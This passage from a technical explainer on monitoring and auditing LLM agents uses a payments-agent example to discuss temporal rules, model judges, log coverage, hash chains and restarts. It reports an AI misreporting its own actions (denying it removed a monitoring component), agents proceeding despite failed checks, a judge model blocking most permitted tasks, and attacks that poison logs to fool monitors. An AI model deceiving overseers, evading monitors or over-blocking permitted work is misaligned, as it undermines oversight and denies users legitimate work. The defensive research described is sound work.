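After record 4, the verdict on R1 for the whole log stays "violated". The monitor should still test the remaining transfers, because the operator wants a count. Ferrando describes the equivalent choice for monitors that block actions. If a monitor stays in its "violated" state after one unapproved request, and the system blocks every action while it is in that state, the agent can do nothing more, even with approval. Resetting the monitor after each refusal doesn't always work, because it can delete approvals that later checks need.

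The monitor's state also includes the running sum for R2 and the invoice counters for R3. The monitor can drop transfers from the sum after 24 hours, but the list of paid invoices only grows. Even so, the monitor needs little computing power. MonPoly processed at least 52,000 events a second on the STAC log, and a small company's payments agent is unlikely to produce that many in a month.

Time limits counted in steps need more care than limits in hours. Ferrando's example rule requires an approval within the last six steps, where a step is any event that reaches the monitor. If someone filters out routine events to save space, fewer steps separate an old approval from the action, so the old approval may satisfy the rule. R1 avoids this problem if the timestamps are right, because it uses clock time.

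### Verdicts on an unfinished log

Without record 4, the verdict on R1 would be inconclusive. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart define three verdicts. A rule is true if every possible continuation of the log satisfies it, false if every possible continuation breaks it, and inconclusive otherwise. R1 starts as inconclusive and either stays inconclusive or becomes false.

Some rules can never leave the inconclusive state. For example, a rule might require the agent to send the supplier a notice after every transfer, but set no deadline. A monitor that reports only final verdicts would never report anything about this rule, because a missing notice may still come and the next transfer may go without one.

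*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) makes such rules more useful by splitting the inconclusive verdict in two, depending on whether the rule would hold if the log stopped now. A transfer without a notice is then marked "currently violated", so the operator can at least see that a notice is outstanding. If it is still missing when the session ends, the monitor records a failure. This suits an agent that finishes its job within one session, but the payments agent stops every midnight, so a transfer at 23:55 with a notice at 00:05 would count as a failure. A one-hour deadline for the notice avoids this problem. The monitor then keeps a list of transfers that still need a notice and records a verdict for each when the notice appears or the hour ends.

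Xiao and colleagues also store the state as a formula instead of a table. The formula describes what the rule still requires, and the monitor rewrites it at each event. For "no refund before an approval", the formula stays the same until either an approval makes it "true" or a refund makes it "false". The work per event does not grow with the length of the log. The method never reports a violation that did not happen, but it can report one late, because the rewriting may not immediately show that two remaining requirements contradict each other.

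All of this assumes that the log contains every relevant event. VIGIL explicitly assumes that anything absent from the log did not happen. Under R1, if an approval was given but not recorded, the monitor then reports a violation that never occurred. An operator therefore needs a separate verdict, "undecidable", for when the log is missing records of past events that the verdict depends on, whereas "inconclusive" is for when the verdict depends on future events. A monitor cannot return "undecidable" for a transfer that left no record, unless another source reveals the transfer.

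A log may also lack the facts needed to check a rule at all. For the customer service tasks of τ²-bench, Xiao and colleagues wrote 37 rules that can be checked from tool names, arguments and the order of calls, and left out rules that need facts from the benchmark's database. An operator who does the same should list the omitted rules, because readers may otherwise assume that the agent complied with them.

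### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested five general rules. Each requires approval for one class of risky action: deleting things, turning off protections, making payments, sending data out, or operating or configuring devices.

The detection rate of 70.1% on AgentDojo is based on the 1,931 successful attacks among 6,680 attacked runs of GPT-4o. In STAC, the rules flagged the final harmful step in 347 of 483 attack chains (71.8%). Most of the misses ended in an action outside the five classes, such as editing a spam rule or changing a calendar entry. The false-alarm rate of 29.3% on benign AgentDojo runs is less certain (95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%) because there were few such runs. STAC contains only attacks, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

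The researchers ran the STAC events through four programs: MonPoly, a version of MonPoly with a machine-checked proof of correctness, an independent monitor called DejaVu, and their own code. All four flagged the same 347 chains. This is good evidence that the monitors apply the formula correctly, but it does not test the conversion, because all four read the same converted events.

The percentages, including the 29.3%, show how well an unapproved risky action predicts a successful attack, not how often the monitor is wrong. The benign runs, meaning those nobody attacked, contain no approvals, so whenever a rule fired on a correctly classified action, the agent had broken the rule as written. The payments agent's log does contain approvals, and an unapproved transfer violates R1 whether or not an attacker caused it. The false-alarm rate for R1 could therefore be far lower than 29.3%, and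 would depend mainly on how reliably the log records approvals.

The results also depend heavily on the agent's job. On the banking tasks, the five rules together flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 19 of 24 benign runs, because banking agents routinely make payments. On the travel tasks, they flagged only 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of benign runs.

A rule has to use the history to separate good payments from bad ones. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs with the same three calls: the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the agent pays a supplier who appears in the past transactions, but in the attacked run it pays an account number that appears only in the text of an email. The researchers therefore replaced the payment rule with one that fires only if the payee does not appear as a sender or recipient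 in earlier account data. They made a similar change to the office-task rule on sending data out, which now fires only on emails to addresses that appear in no directory or calendar entry.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banking, any payment | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking, payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office, any sending of data | 42.5% | 15.2% |
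| Office, email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The benign banking figures come from only 25 runs, so the drop from 44.0% to 24.0% is a drop from 11 flagged runs to 6. The direction of the effect is certain, because a narrower rule can only remove flags, but its size is less certain. Across the benign banking runs of all the models in AgentDojo, the change cleared 75 of 700 runs.

Whether the narrower rule is better depends on how rare attacks are and how much work it takes to read a flagged run. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 banking runs are successful attacks. At the rates in the table, the rule on any payment would flag about 8 of them and 436 harmless runs. The rule on unknown payees would flag about 7 attacks and 238 harmless runs. Most operators would probably accept missing one more attack to avoid reading about 200 harmless runs, but even then only about 3% of the flagged runs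 would be attacks. The narrower rule also cannot flag a diverted payment to a known payee, the same gap that Yu and colleagues found in their banking policy.

The choice of event types matters about as much as the choice of rule. Kekatos and colleagues classified 54 tools by hand and found that their keywords had classified 47 of them correctly. When they reran the AgentDojo test with the hand-made classes for those tools, without changing the agents or the rules, detection with the five general rules rose to 79.9% and the rate of firing on benign runs rose to 43.9%.

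The timing of the flags also matters to an operator who wants to block actions. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7%, a rule fired only at that call, which is still early enough to block it if a gate holds the call while the monitor decides.

A rule that uses the history is reliable only if the history is accurate, and text written by outsiders can corrupt the records a monitor relies on. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this problem in the case they tested by accepting a result only if it answered a lookup the agent had issued.

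The five general rules did much worse on R-Judge, a benchmark of 571 agent records labeled safe or unsafe. They flagged 71 of the 301 unsafe records (23.6%) and 44 of the 270 safe ones (16.3%). Kekatos and colleagues explain that the harm in most of the unsafe records lies in the content, such as a leak of private information, a false claim or dangerous advice, so a rule about approvals cannot detect it.

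This is probably only part of the explanation, because Xiao and colleagues obtained a very different result on R-Judge without using a model to reach the verdicts. They derived their rules from the benchmark's own list of risk types and caught 87.0% of the unsafe records, and 97.0% of the records they flagged were unsafe. Their rules can also match patterns in arguments, tool results and the agent's own text. The gap therefore seems to come more from using five general rules than from a limit on what rules can do. The comparison somewhat favors Xiao and colleagues, since rules based on a benchmark's list of risks are more likely to match its labels. Two of the three researchers also work at Sponsio Labs, and their monitor grew out of that company's software. They report that the records they missed were ones where the problem lay in the meaning, which partly supports the original explanation.

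### Solvers, combined monitors and learned models

VIGIL checks a stored run with a logic solver, a program that determines whether a set of statements can all be true together. It gives the solver the facts of the run and the requirements of one rule. If the facts contradict the requirements, the run breaks the rule. The solver also returns a smallest set of requirements that conflicts with the facts, which identifies the event at fault. In the six records above, the transfer at record 4 would conflict with the requirement that it have a recent approval. VIGIL's rule language can require a response within the next few events but cannot set a limit in hours, so it would need an extension to express R1.

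The language model Claude Opus 4.6 drafts VIGIL's rules from written instructions, and ordinary code does the rest. Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs that they had labelled by hand, 72 with a violation and 80 without. It caught 69 of the 72 (95.8%) and wrongly flagged 8 of the 80. A version that ignored call arguments caught only 63.9%, because many violations depended on which file or object a command touched.

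In one run, VIGIL missed a violation when the agent called a script that wrote an unencrypted archive and then deleted the original file without the integrity check that the policy required. The log recorded only the call to the script, so the deletion never became an event. In another run, VIGIL wrongly flagged an agent for moving a single appointment. The policy restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the model left out the word "bulk" when it drafted the rule.

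Li and colleagues chose the 152 runs because each had an enforceable policy. On 216 further runs with published sets of agent instructions from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, VIGIL raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34 of them. In one confirmed case, the instructions required the agent to stop if a command-line program was older than a certain version. The version check did not return the needed result, but the agent continued.

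VIGIL drafts a rule from the actions and argument names it finds in the run. To count violations over many sessions, it would be safer to draft each rule once, have a person read it, and apply the same version throughout. Otherwise, a change in the monthly count might come from a change in the rule's wording.

Different monitors can check different things. Ferrando combined a temporal monitor, which checked for a recent approval and a recent backup, with a short program that checked where a report was going and whether it contained a secret. Of the 34 tool requests in the test, six were unsafe. Each monitor alone let two of these through, but together they blocked all six and none of the safe requests. In one case, the record wrongly marked a secret report as harmless. The temporal monitor relied on that mark, while the program checked the report's text. Ferrando wrote the cases to test this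 combination, so they show how the two monitors complement each other but not how often they would make mistakes in ordinary use.

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) counts how often the agent moves from one situation to another after each action and builds a probability model from the counts. It then uses a program called a model checker to calculate, for example, the chance that the agent will finish its task or the number of steps it will need. In the paper's example, a software-repair agent that has formed a hypothesis about a bug searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls the other 25%.

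Such a model could show that the payments agent has asked for approval less often since a software update, which would be worth investigating, but not whether a particular transfer broke R1. An estimate based only on counts also gives zero probability to anything that has not happened yet, including a first violation. AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and Koohestani reports no detection or false-alarm rates.

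### Model judges

Some rules depend on what a text means, such as a rule that the agent must not give a supplier a false reason for a late payment. A common way to check these rules is to give the log and the rule to a second language model and ask whether the agent broke the rule.

The judge seems to do worse when it has to keep track of the order of events. Li and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same 152 runs as VIGIL. It caught 48 of the 72 violations (66.7%) and wrongly flagged 5 of the 80 clean runs, so it agreed with the human labels on 123 runs (81%), compared with 141 (93%) for VIGIL. On AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals the violation, the judge caught 99.0% of violations and VIGIL caught 99.3%, with almost the same number of false alarms.

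Alamdari and colleagues found the same weakness in controlled experiments. Language models became less accurate as the relevant events moved further apart and as the number of rules and event types grew. A month's log from the payments agent has all of these features. For example, hundreds of unrelated records may separate an approval from its transfer. Alamdari and colleagues therefore recommend having the model label one text at a time, for example as an approval, and having a temporal monitor check the order of the labels. With this division, even small models matched or outperformed the most capable models judging alone.

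A judge can also object to too much. Xiao and colleagues tested agents on customer service tasks where written procedures permitted some requests and forbade others. Without any check, the agents completed 91% of the permitted tasks. When a second model judged every call, they completed only 24%, although the judge stopped 98% of the forbidden requests. Their rule-based monitor also stopped 98%, and the agents still completed 90% of the permitted tasks. Results varied by 2 to 4 percentage points between repeated tests with the judge and by at most 0.4 with the rules, which matters to an operator who wants the same count each time they check a log.

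For content rules, there may be no certain answer to compare a judge with. Xiao and colleagues cite F1 scores on R-Judge of 74.4% for GPT-4o and about 89% for human readers. F1 combines the share of unsafe records caught with the share of flags that were correct. Careful human readers still disagreed with some of the labels, so a judge that disagrees with a label is not always wrong.

In the payments agent's log, a model judge would mostly have to decide whether an email from the bookkeeper approves a particular payment. Suppose September has 400 transfers, all approved by email, and the judge misses 2% of the approvals. R1 will then appear to have eight violations, but whoever reviews the flagged transfers will find the emails and correct the count. It is worse if the judge reads "fine, let me look at it tomorrow" as an approval, because the transfer then passes and nobody looks at it again.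 The operator should therefore also check a random sample of the passed transfers by hand. The errors in that sample indicate roughly how many violations the judge misses, which the operator needs to know to estimate a violation rate.

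## What the log must contain and why it can be trusted

Reading a sample of passed transfers by hand can reveal a judge's mistakes, but only for transfers that were logged with the facts the rule depends on. Even then, the check is worth little if someone could have edited the records unnoticed.

### One missing field

Suppose the bookkeeper's approvals from the six-record example never reached the log, perhaps because the approval button stores them in another system. Three transfers remain: 1,800 euros to Alder on Tuesday at 09:00, and 600 euros to Birch on Wednesday at 11:00 and again at 15:00. The monitor could determine from the approvals that only the 11:00 transfer broke R1. Without them, the log would be the same whether the bookkeeper had approved all three transfers or none, so any monitor's verdict on R1 should be "undecidable" for each transfer. The monitor can still check R2,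 which needs only times and amounts.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Auditable Agents*. If a field that a structural rule requires is missing from every record that could help to decide the rule, the rule is undecidable, however many events the log contains. For R1, those records include approvals as well as transfers. The proof is short because they count a rule as decidable only if the records between them supply every required field, and they admit that this is "not a deep result". In practice, a developer who leaves approvals out of the log format makes R1 uncheckable for as long as the agent uses that format.

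The result can show that a rule is uncheckable, but it can't confirm that a rule is checkable. If only one of 400 transfers has an approval number, the field is no longer missing from every record, but R1 may still be undecidable for the other 399. Operators should therefore count undecidable transfers as well as undecidable rules.

The definition is also a little too strict. Suppose the log omits every payee but contains all of the bookkeeper's approvals, none of which came in the 24 hours before a certain transfer. We can tell that the transfer broke R1, no matter who received the money, even though a required field is missing.

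### Checking as much as the log allows

Older work handles such cases. In *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011), Garg, Jia and Datta present an algorithm for checking compliance with the HIPAA Privacy Rule, which governs health information in the United States. They assume that audit logs are incomplete and grow over time, and that some policy conditions are subjective, so no program can evaluate them. The algorithm checks as much of the policy as the current log allows and outputs a "residual policy" containing only the conditions that need more information. It runs again when that information arrives. The published version, *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011), calls the algorithm "reduce".

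Suppose the payments agent's September log settles R1 for 396 of 400 transfers. Three of the others depend on emails nobody has labelled yet, and one depends on an approval the bookkeeper gave by phone. A residual policy for R1 would consist of four conditions, such as "the email of 4 September approves 600 euros to Birch". This is much more useful than a single "undecidable" for the month, because the operator can check them with the bookkeeper.

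Garg and colleagues also prove that the algorithm enforces every safety property and every co-safety property if the log records all relevant actions. A co-safety property is one that, when fulfilled, can be confirmed after a finite number of actions, such as "the agent eventually pays invoice 311". The guarantee fails if the log is incomplete, because neither a residual policy nor an "undecidable" verdict can account for a transfer that left no record.

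### Measuring what is missing

Nian and colleagues define separate measures for missing events, missing fields and uncheckable rules:

- Action coverage is the number of rule-relevant actions that appear in the log, divided by the number that took place.
- Record fidelity is the share of the necessary fields that a record contains, averaged over the actions that appear in the log.
- The share of decidable rules is the number of rules for which the log supports a verdict of "comply" or "violate", divided by the number of rules.

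Suppose the agent made 400 transfers in September and the log shows 392 of them. Each record should contain the time, payee, amount and invoice number, but the harness never stored the invoice number. Counting only transfers, action coverage is 392/400, or 98%, and record fidelity is 3/4, or 75%. R3 is undecidable without invoice numbers. If the log contains the approvals, it has the fields needed to decide R1 and R2, so the share of decidable rules is 2/3.

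Low fidelity can do more damage than low coverage. A log that records "transfer made" 400 times has perfect coverage but can't be used to check any of the three rules. The share of decidable rules can also be misleadingly high. In the example, R1 counts as decidable even though any of the eight missing transfers could have broken it.

The operator cannot calculate coverage from the log alone, because the log does not show how many actions are missing. The 400 must come from another source, such as the bank statement for payments. Many other actions have no such source. If the agent reads a confidential email and the harness fails to record it, the mail server may or may not have a trace of the access. In that case the operator should report coverage as unknown, not 100%.

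A log can contain every completed action and still omit how the agent got there. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log holds only the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the message was routine or a way around the check. They therefore also measure the share of phases, such as retries and approvals, that the log covers. But a phase missing from the log may never have happened, or it may have happened without being recorded, and the same problem arises at restarts. They suggest marking the start and end of each phase but leave the general question open.

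### What recorded runs contain

Public collections of agent runs give some idea of what developers record by default. Kekatos and colleagues searched the three collections on which they had tested their rules:

| Share of runs with | AgentDojo (6,899 runs) | STAC (483) | R-Judge (571) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| The recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
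| The object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Real timestamps | none | none | none |
| The state before and after an action | none | none | none |

R1 cannot be checked on any of these logs because they record no times and almost no approvals. When the researchers removed and restored fields in 1,545 AgentDojo banking runs, they could test rules about payees but not rules about approvals or time limits.

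AgentDojo runs contain no approvals to log. An approval responds to something the agent has proposed, but the user sends only one message per run, which sets the task at the start. In STAC, users do get further turns. The researchers found clear permission in the text of 39 of the 483 attacks, but in only three did it come before the harmful step, when it could have authorised that step.

They then searched 1,980 runs from τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. τ-bench's instructions tell the agent to get the customer's confirmation before it changes anything, and customers send about seven messages per run. The search found explicit permission before the change in 1,039 runs (52.5%), which is about 59% of the runs that needed it, since 88.7% of all runs contain a change. In the other runs that needed permission, the agent may have acted without it, or the search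 may have missed the customer's wording.

The comparison suggests that recording approvals is feasible if the agent's procedure includes them. Adding an approval column to the log is useless if the agent never asks for approval. However, none of τ-bench's 26 tools records an approval, so a monitor would have to find each one in the conversation, which would introduce labelling errors.

### A record with twelve fields

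Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every event. The record of the payments agent's transfer on Tuesday at 09:00 might look like this:

| Field | Example |
| --- | --- |
| timestamp | Tuesday 09:00 |
| actor | payments agent |
| tool | bank interface |
| action | transfer |
| object | invoice 311 |
| recipient | Alder |
| source | supplier register, which supplied the account number |
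| approval_id | 57 |
| session_id | Tuesday's session |
| state_before | invoice 311 unpaid |
| state_after | invoice 311 paid |
| trust_domain | the company's own records |

The monitor uses the approval number to find the approval, which needs its own record with a time, payee and amount. The invoice number is enough to check R3. R1 and R2 both require the amount, but the list has no separate field for it, so the payments company would have to add a thirteenth field. Other operators will probably find similar omissions when they compare the list with their own rules.

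The researchers think recording the fields adds little overhead because the harness has all of them when it calls a tool. This seems right for most fields, but the harness might have to query the bank or the accounting system to get the state before and after an action.

### Refusals and attempts to stop

The twelve fields do not include whether the action took effect. A log of completed transfers cannot distinguish an agent that behaves well from one whose gate blocks its bad attempts. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) separates the agent's behavior from the gate's effectiveness with the equation e = a × b, where a is the chance that the agent attempts something outside its permitted scope at a given step, b is the chance that the attempt takes effect, and e is the chance of an out-of-scope effect.

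Suppose that in 1,000 steps one agent requests 20 unapproved transfers and its gate lets one through. Its rate of unapproved requests per step (a) is 2%, the share of those requests that get through (b) is 5%, and its rate of completed violations per step (e) is 0.1%. A second agent requests only one unapproved transfer in 1,000 steps but has no gate, so a is 0.1%, b is 100% and e is 0.1%. Both logs show one completed violation, but the first agent would be far more dangerous if its gate failed. The operator needs a record of each refused request to estimate a and b separately. Even then, a is not fixed, because a refusal can change what the agent tries next.

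Bouke's minimum record has one row per attempt. It includes:

- identifiers for the run, task, model and agent
- whether the agent could have completed the task within its permitted scope
- the number of the attempt, the number allowed, and whether the agent knew the limit
- the outcome, such as completion, a safe stop, a blocked attempt or an out-of-scope effect
- whether the agent tried to stop, and whether the harness let it
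- whether a monitor was watching or ended the run
- what happened after an out-of-scope effect
- the location of the raw log

The entry on stopping is based on a real case. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort a task, but the command failed because of a misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times. Without this entry, the log would show only that the agent carried on.

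Few published tests record this much. Of the 102 agent evaluations Bouke examined, 23 distinguished blocked attempts from completed ones, 12 of them only partially. None released everything his estimates require. The figure of 23 is approximate because a second reader, who checked a sample, often disagreed with the first on such questions, and because Bouke treated evaluations that did not mention the distinction as lacking it.

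### Having a log and having the evidence

A log can exist and look orderly without containing enough evidence to explain a decision. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests how often it is a mistake to accept a log as evidence on those grounds. Its 64 synthetic cases combine eight types of record, such as provenance graphs and signed delegation tokens, with eight conditions. In one condition the evidence is complete. In the others, Solozobov removed something, such as the approval or the policy that applied, or made the records contradict each other about who acted. Only the eight complete cases contain enough evidence to answer every question about the decision.

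A check that required only that a trace exist accepted 56 cases, 48 of them wrongly. A check for a ledger, such as a signed or hash-chained record, accepted 40, 32 of them wrongly. Both accepted all eight cases that lacked evidence of who had authorised the action, and R1 is undecidable without that evidence. Two stricter checks accepted only the eight complete cases. One required four kinds of document together, and the other applied a validator suited to each type of record.

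Solozobov also tested a program that judged each property separately, such as who acted and on whose authority. It too accepted only the complete cases, but only 56% of its individual judgements were correct, so it was much better at rejecting a log than at identifying what the log lacked. Because the cases are artificial and a fixed set of rules determined the right answers, the error rates show which gaps a superficial check overlooks, but not how common those gaps are in practice. An operator choosing a logging product can still apply these results by asking the vendor to show who approved one particular payment, and when, instead of asking whether the product keeps a ledger.

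### Who writes the record

The agent should not write the audit log. It may describe its own actions wrongly, as GPT-6 Astra did when it denied having removed a monitoring component. Whatever leads an agent to break a rule may also lead it to leave the violation out of the log. Bouke treats concealment as missing data that makes estimates of both attempts and completed violations too low. The harness is better suited to writing the log because it can copy the payee and amount from the call it actually sends to the bank.

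The agent must also be unable to edit the log entries that the harness writes. An agent that can run commands in a container may be able to edit a log stored there. The log should therefore be on a separate system for which the agent has no password or key, and the harness should have permission to add entries but not change them.

In Sterling's *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026), agents can propose changes but cannot decide whether to make them. A central component checks each proposal against a list of invariants, and only this component can change the system's state or write to the log. For each decision, it writes exactly one entry, which records either the new state and proof that the invariants hold, or a refusal and the invariant that the proposal would have broken.

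Sterling gives the example of two agents that share a budget of $100,000, where one wants to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. If each acts independently and writes to a shared log, they can spend $105,000 and leave an accurate record of it. The central component receives both proposals and refuses one. Sterling proves that the design records every such decision, but assumes that the surrounding harness works and relies on it to record outside signals faithfully. The proof therefore can't rule out a payment that reached the bank by another route.

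Even with a reliable harness, text from outsiders can mislead the monitor. Kekatos and colleagues took 403 banking runs that their monitor had flagged for payments to unknown payees and added one line, formatted like an entry in an account directory, that named the attacker's account. The monitor then treated the payee as known in 94% of the runs. In a similar test on 203 office runs, the figure was 99%. Mentioning the account in ordinary prose had no effect. The fix mentioned earlier, which accepts a result only if it answers a lookup the agent made, reduced both figures to zero, but it would not stop an attacker who controls the system that answers the lookup.

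### A hash chain with three records

Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection for a log. At the first level, anyone with access can change an entry undetected. At the second, the log is append-only. At the third, the log is hash-chained, so a changed entry no longer matches the entries after it. At the fourth, the log is signed, so outsiders can verify it without relying on the operator's system. Only two of the agent safety and auditing approaches they surveyed offered tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

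A hash function H turns data of any length into a short value. In a hash chain, the value stored with each record depends on the record and on the previous value: hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ), where rᵢ is record number i. For example, a very simple hash function for a log of transfers could multiply the previous hash by 7, add the amount of the transfer, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. The chain starts from 0.

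| | Record | Calculation | Hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Tuesday 09:00, Alder, 1,800 | 7 × 0 + 1,800 = 1,800 | 54 |
| 2 | Wednesday 11:00, Birch, 600 | 7 × 54 + 600 = 978 | 8 |
| 3 | Wednesday 15:00, Birch, 600 | 7 × 8 + 600 = 656 | 74 |

To verify the log, an auditor recalculates the hashes and compares them with the stored ones. If someone changes the amount in record 2 to 500 euros to match an approval for that sum, the calculation gives 7 × 54 + 500 = 878 and a hash of 5, but the stored hash is 8. If the person also replaces the 8 with a 5, the hash of record 3 no longer matches, because 7 × 5 + 600 = 635 gives 53 instead of the stored 74.

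A real chain hashes the whole record, including the time and payee, with a function such as SHA-256. The simple function here would not detect a change from 600 to 697 euros, because adding 97 leaves the remainder the same. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

The chain alone does not stop someone who can rewrite the whole file. The method for calculating the hashes is public, so they can replace the last two hashes with 5 and 53 and produce a valid chain. To make this harder, the logging system signs each hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. Someone who edits the file but lacks the private key can't sign the new hashes, so the key must be kept where the agent cannot reach it.

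Signing a log later gives weaker protection. If the operator signs September's log in October, the signature can reveal changes made after the signing, but, as Nian and colleagues point out, it does not show that the log was intact before then.

### Cut-off tails and missing events

Suppose somebody deletes record 3 and changes nothing else. Records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain with the hashes 54 and 8, and their signatures are genuine. Nothing in the file shows that it used to be longer.

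To detect this, the operator needs an anchor, a copy of the latest hash and the number of records, stored where someone tampering with the log can't change it. For example, the logging system could email "3 records, last hash 74" to the company's outside auditor every midnight. Neither a log with two records nor the rewritten chain ending in 53 would match that email.

An anchor protects only the records that existed when the system sent it. If somebody deletes Thursday afternoon's records before that night's anchor goes out at midnight, the log still agrees with the previous night's anchor. More frequent anchors shorten this window. The auditor also has to know when each anchor is due, because a person who wants to hide a deletion could also stop the emails that carry the anchors.

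None of these methods can reveal an event that never entered the log. If the agent runs a script that pays a supplier without going through the harness, the chain is valid, every signature is genuine and every anchor matches, but the payment is missing. The operator can find it only by comparing the log with an independent record, for example by matching each payment on a bank statement to one transfer in the log. A payment without a match shows that the log is incomplete, and the payment may also be a violation.

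### Recording before acting

To avoid losing a payment from the log in a crash, the harness can write part of its record in advance:

1. The harness records that it is about to send 1,800 euros to Alder for invoice 311, under approval 57.
2. It waits until the log's storage system confirms that it has saved the entry.
3. It sends the payment request to the bank, with a reference number that is also in the entry.
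4. It records the bank's answer.

After a crash between steps 2 and 4, the log contains an announced transfer but no result. The operator can use the reference number to ask the bank whether the payment went through. The monitor should not count the transfer as completed until the bank confirms it, or it may report violations that never occurred.

This design guarantees a record only if the agent has no other way to pay, so the component that writes the entry should hold the only credentials for the bank. The design also prevents the agent from paying anyone while the log's storage system is down. Most companies would probably accept that for payments, but for an agent that controls a cooling system, stopping could be worse than acting without a record.

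Nian and colleagues built Aegis, a program that runs between an agent and its tools. Before a tool runs, Aegis extracts the text from the call, checks it for signs of risk and applies the operator's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. It also produces signed, hash-chained records. In the developers' own test of 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. A user would not notice the delay, because a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

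At the median delay, 400 transfers over a month would take about 3.3 seconds longer in total. The reported delay covers the extraction, a network request, the risk check and the rules, but the description does not include waiting for the storage system to confirm an entry. An operator who wants step 2 should measure that wait separately. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers selected and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. These figures come from the tool's developers, who acknowledge that independent tests would strengthen them.

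### Cost

Detailed logs can be expensive to keep and process. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) describe a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and check their credit. They argue that keeping and processing every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents would become impractical. The data is also spread across companies that do not share it, and people have to review the alerts that monitoring produces, many of which are false.

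They recommend recording only as much detail as is useful, and monitoring high-risk agents more closely than agents that, say, summarise meetings. They cite network security, where companies record a sample of traffic, such as one data packet in a thousand. A shared format for agent logs would let the same monitoring tools work across companies.

Sampling suits some purposes, but it doesn't work for rules like R1 and R3. A double payment can be found only if the log contains both payments. If the log kept a random tenth of all transfers, it would contain both only 1% of the time. If it also kept a random tenth of the approvals, 90% of the approved transfers in it would appear to break R1. The operator should therefore record every action that a rule refers to, and save money by keeping less of the model's reasoning and other long texts. At one kilobyte each, records of 400 transfers and 400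 approvals take up less than a megabyte.

Checking can be made to use less computing in a similar way. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one of its safety filters from 23% to about 1% by running a lightweight check on everything and a more compute-intensive one only on what looked risky. The payments company could likewise use its model judge only on emails that might be approvals.

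### Privacy

A log that is good evidence also reveals a lot about the people in it. Lu, Miklau and Immerman (2012), in *Auditing a database under retention policies*, observed that an accurate audit log can seriously threaten privacy, and that accurate auditing conflicts with limits on how long a company may keep data. This conflict affects R3. If the company deletes payment records after a year, it cannot detect that the agent has paid a 13-month-old invoice again.

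Nian and colleagues reply that privacy concerns justify designing logs carefully but not abandoning them. They suggest recording only what the rules require, removing or encrypting sensitive details, and storing hashes instead of full texts. For R3, the company could delete the emails and keep only a list of paid invoice numbers, with a code for each supplier. The researchers concede that they have not established which of these techniques preserve enough detail for an audit.

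Removing a record from a hash chain breaks the chain just as tampering does, so deletion has to be planned for. One solution is to store the text of each email separately and put only its hash in the record. The company can then delete the email later, and the chain stays valid. If the text is short or predictable, someone could guess it ("fine, go ahead"), hash the guess and compare it with the hash in the record. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing prevents this, provided the company deletes the random value along with the email.

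After the email is deleted, the log still shows that somebody labelled it as an approval, but nobody can check whether the label was right. The company should therefore finish reviewing its sample of approvals before the emails expire.

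## What restarts do to the check

The payments agent stops every midnight, so its September log covers at least thirty sessions. If the operator checks each session separately, the monitor starts each day without any information from the day before. Joining the sessions solves part of this problem. Solving the rest depends on why the agent stopped and what the harness loaded at restart.

### Four kinds of restart

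In a planned restart, the harness finishes the current action, saves what the agent will need and stops. The midnight stop is one example, but planned restarts can be far more frequent. *TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shuts down an agent's container between two actions to free memory for other agents on the same server. The system first saves a recovery record that links the agent's state, the versions of its files and its configuration. If the save fails, or if something the agent needs exists only in a running process, the container stays up. On restart, the system rebuilds the files and settings, but it does not repeat the finished action or restore the memory of running programs. A separate controller keeps the agent's history throughout, so an operator could reasonably count the work before and after these restarts as one session. However, a monitor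 that kept its running sum for R2 inside the container would lose that sum at each restart.

In a crash, the harness cannot save anything, and the agent restarts from whatever state already exists. Someone can also deliberately return the agent to a saved state by loading an earlier copy, for example because the agent has damaged a file. In a third kind of restart, the operator changes the agent's model, prompt or memory. These can happen together. For example, after a crash, the operator might load yesterday's copy and switch to a newer model.

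If the monitor runs inside the harness, each kind of restart leaves the following in place:

| Restart | Agent | Monitor | Log | Outside world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planned | Saved notes and files, usually with an empty context | Whatever the harness saved | Complete up to the stop | Unchanged |
| After a crash | The last saved state | The last saved state, or nothing | May lack the latest actions | Includes actions the log may lack |
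| Return to a saved state | An earlier state | An earlier state, if it was part of the copy | Complete only if it was not part of the copy | Still includes everything the agent has done since |
| Changed model, prompt or memory | Old files, possibly new behaviour | Intact if saved, but tool names may have changed | Complete, but covers two different agents | Unchanged |

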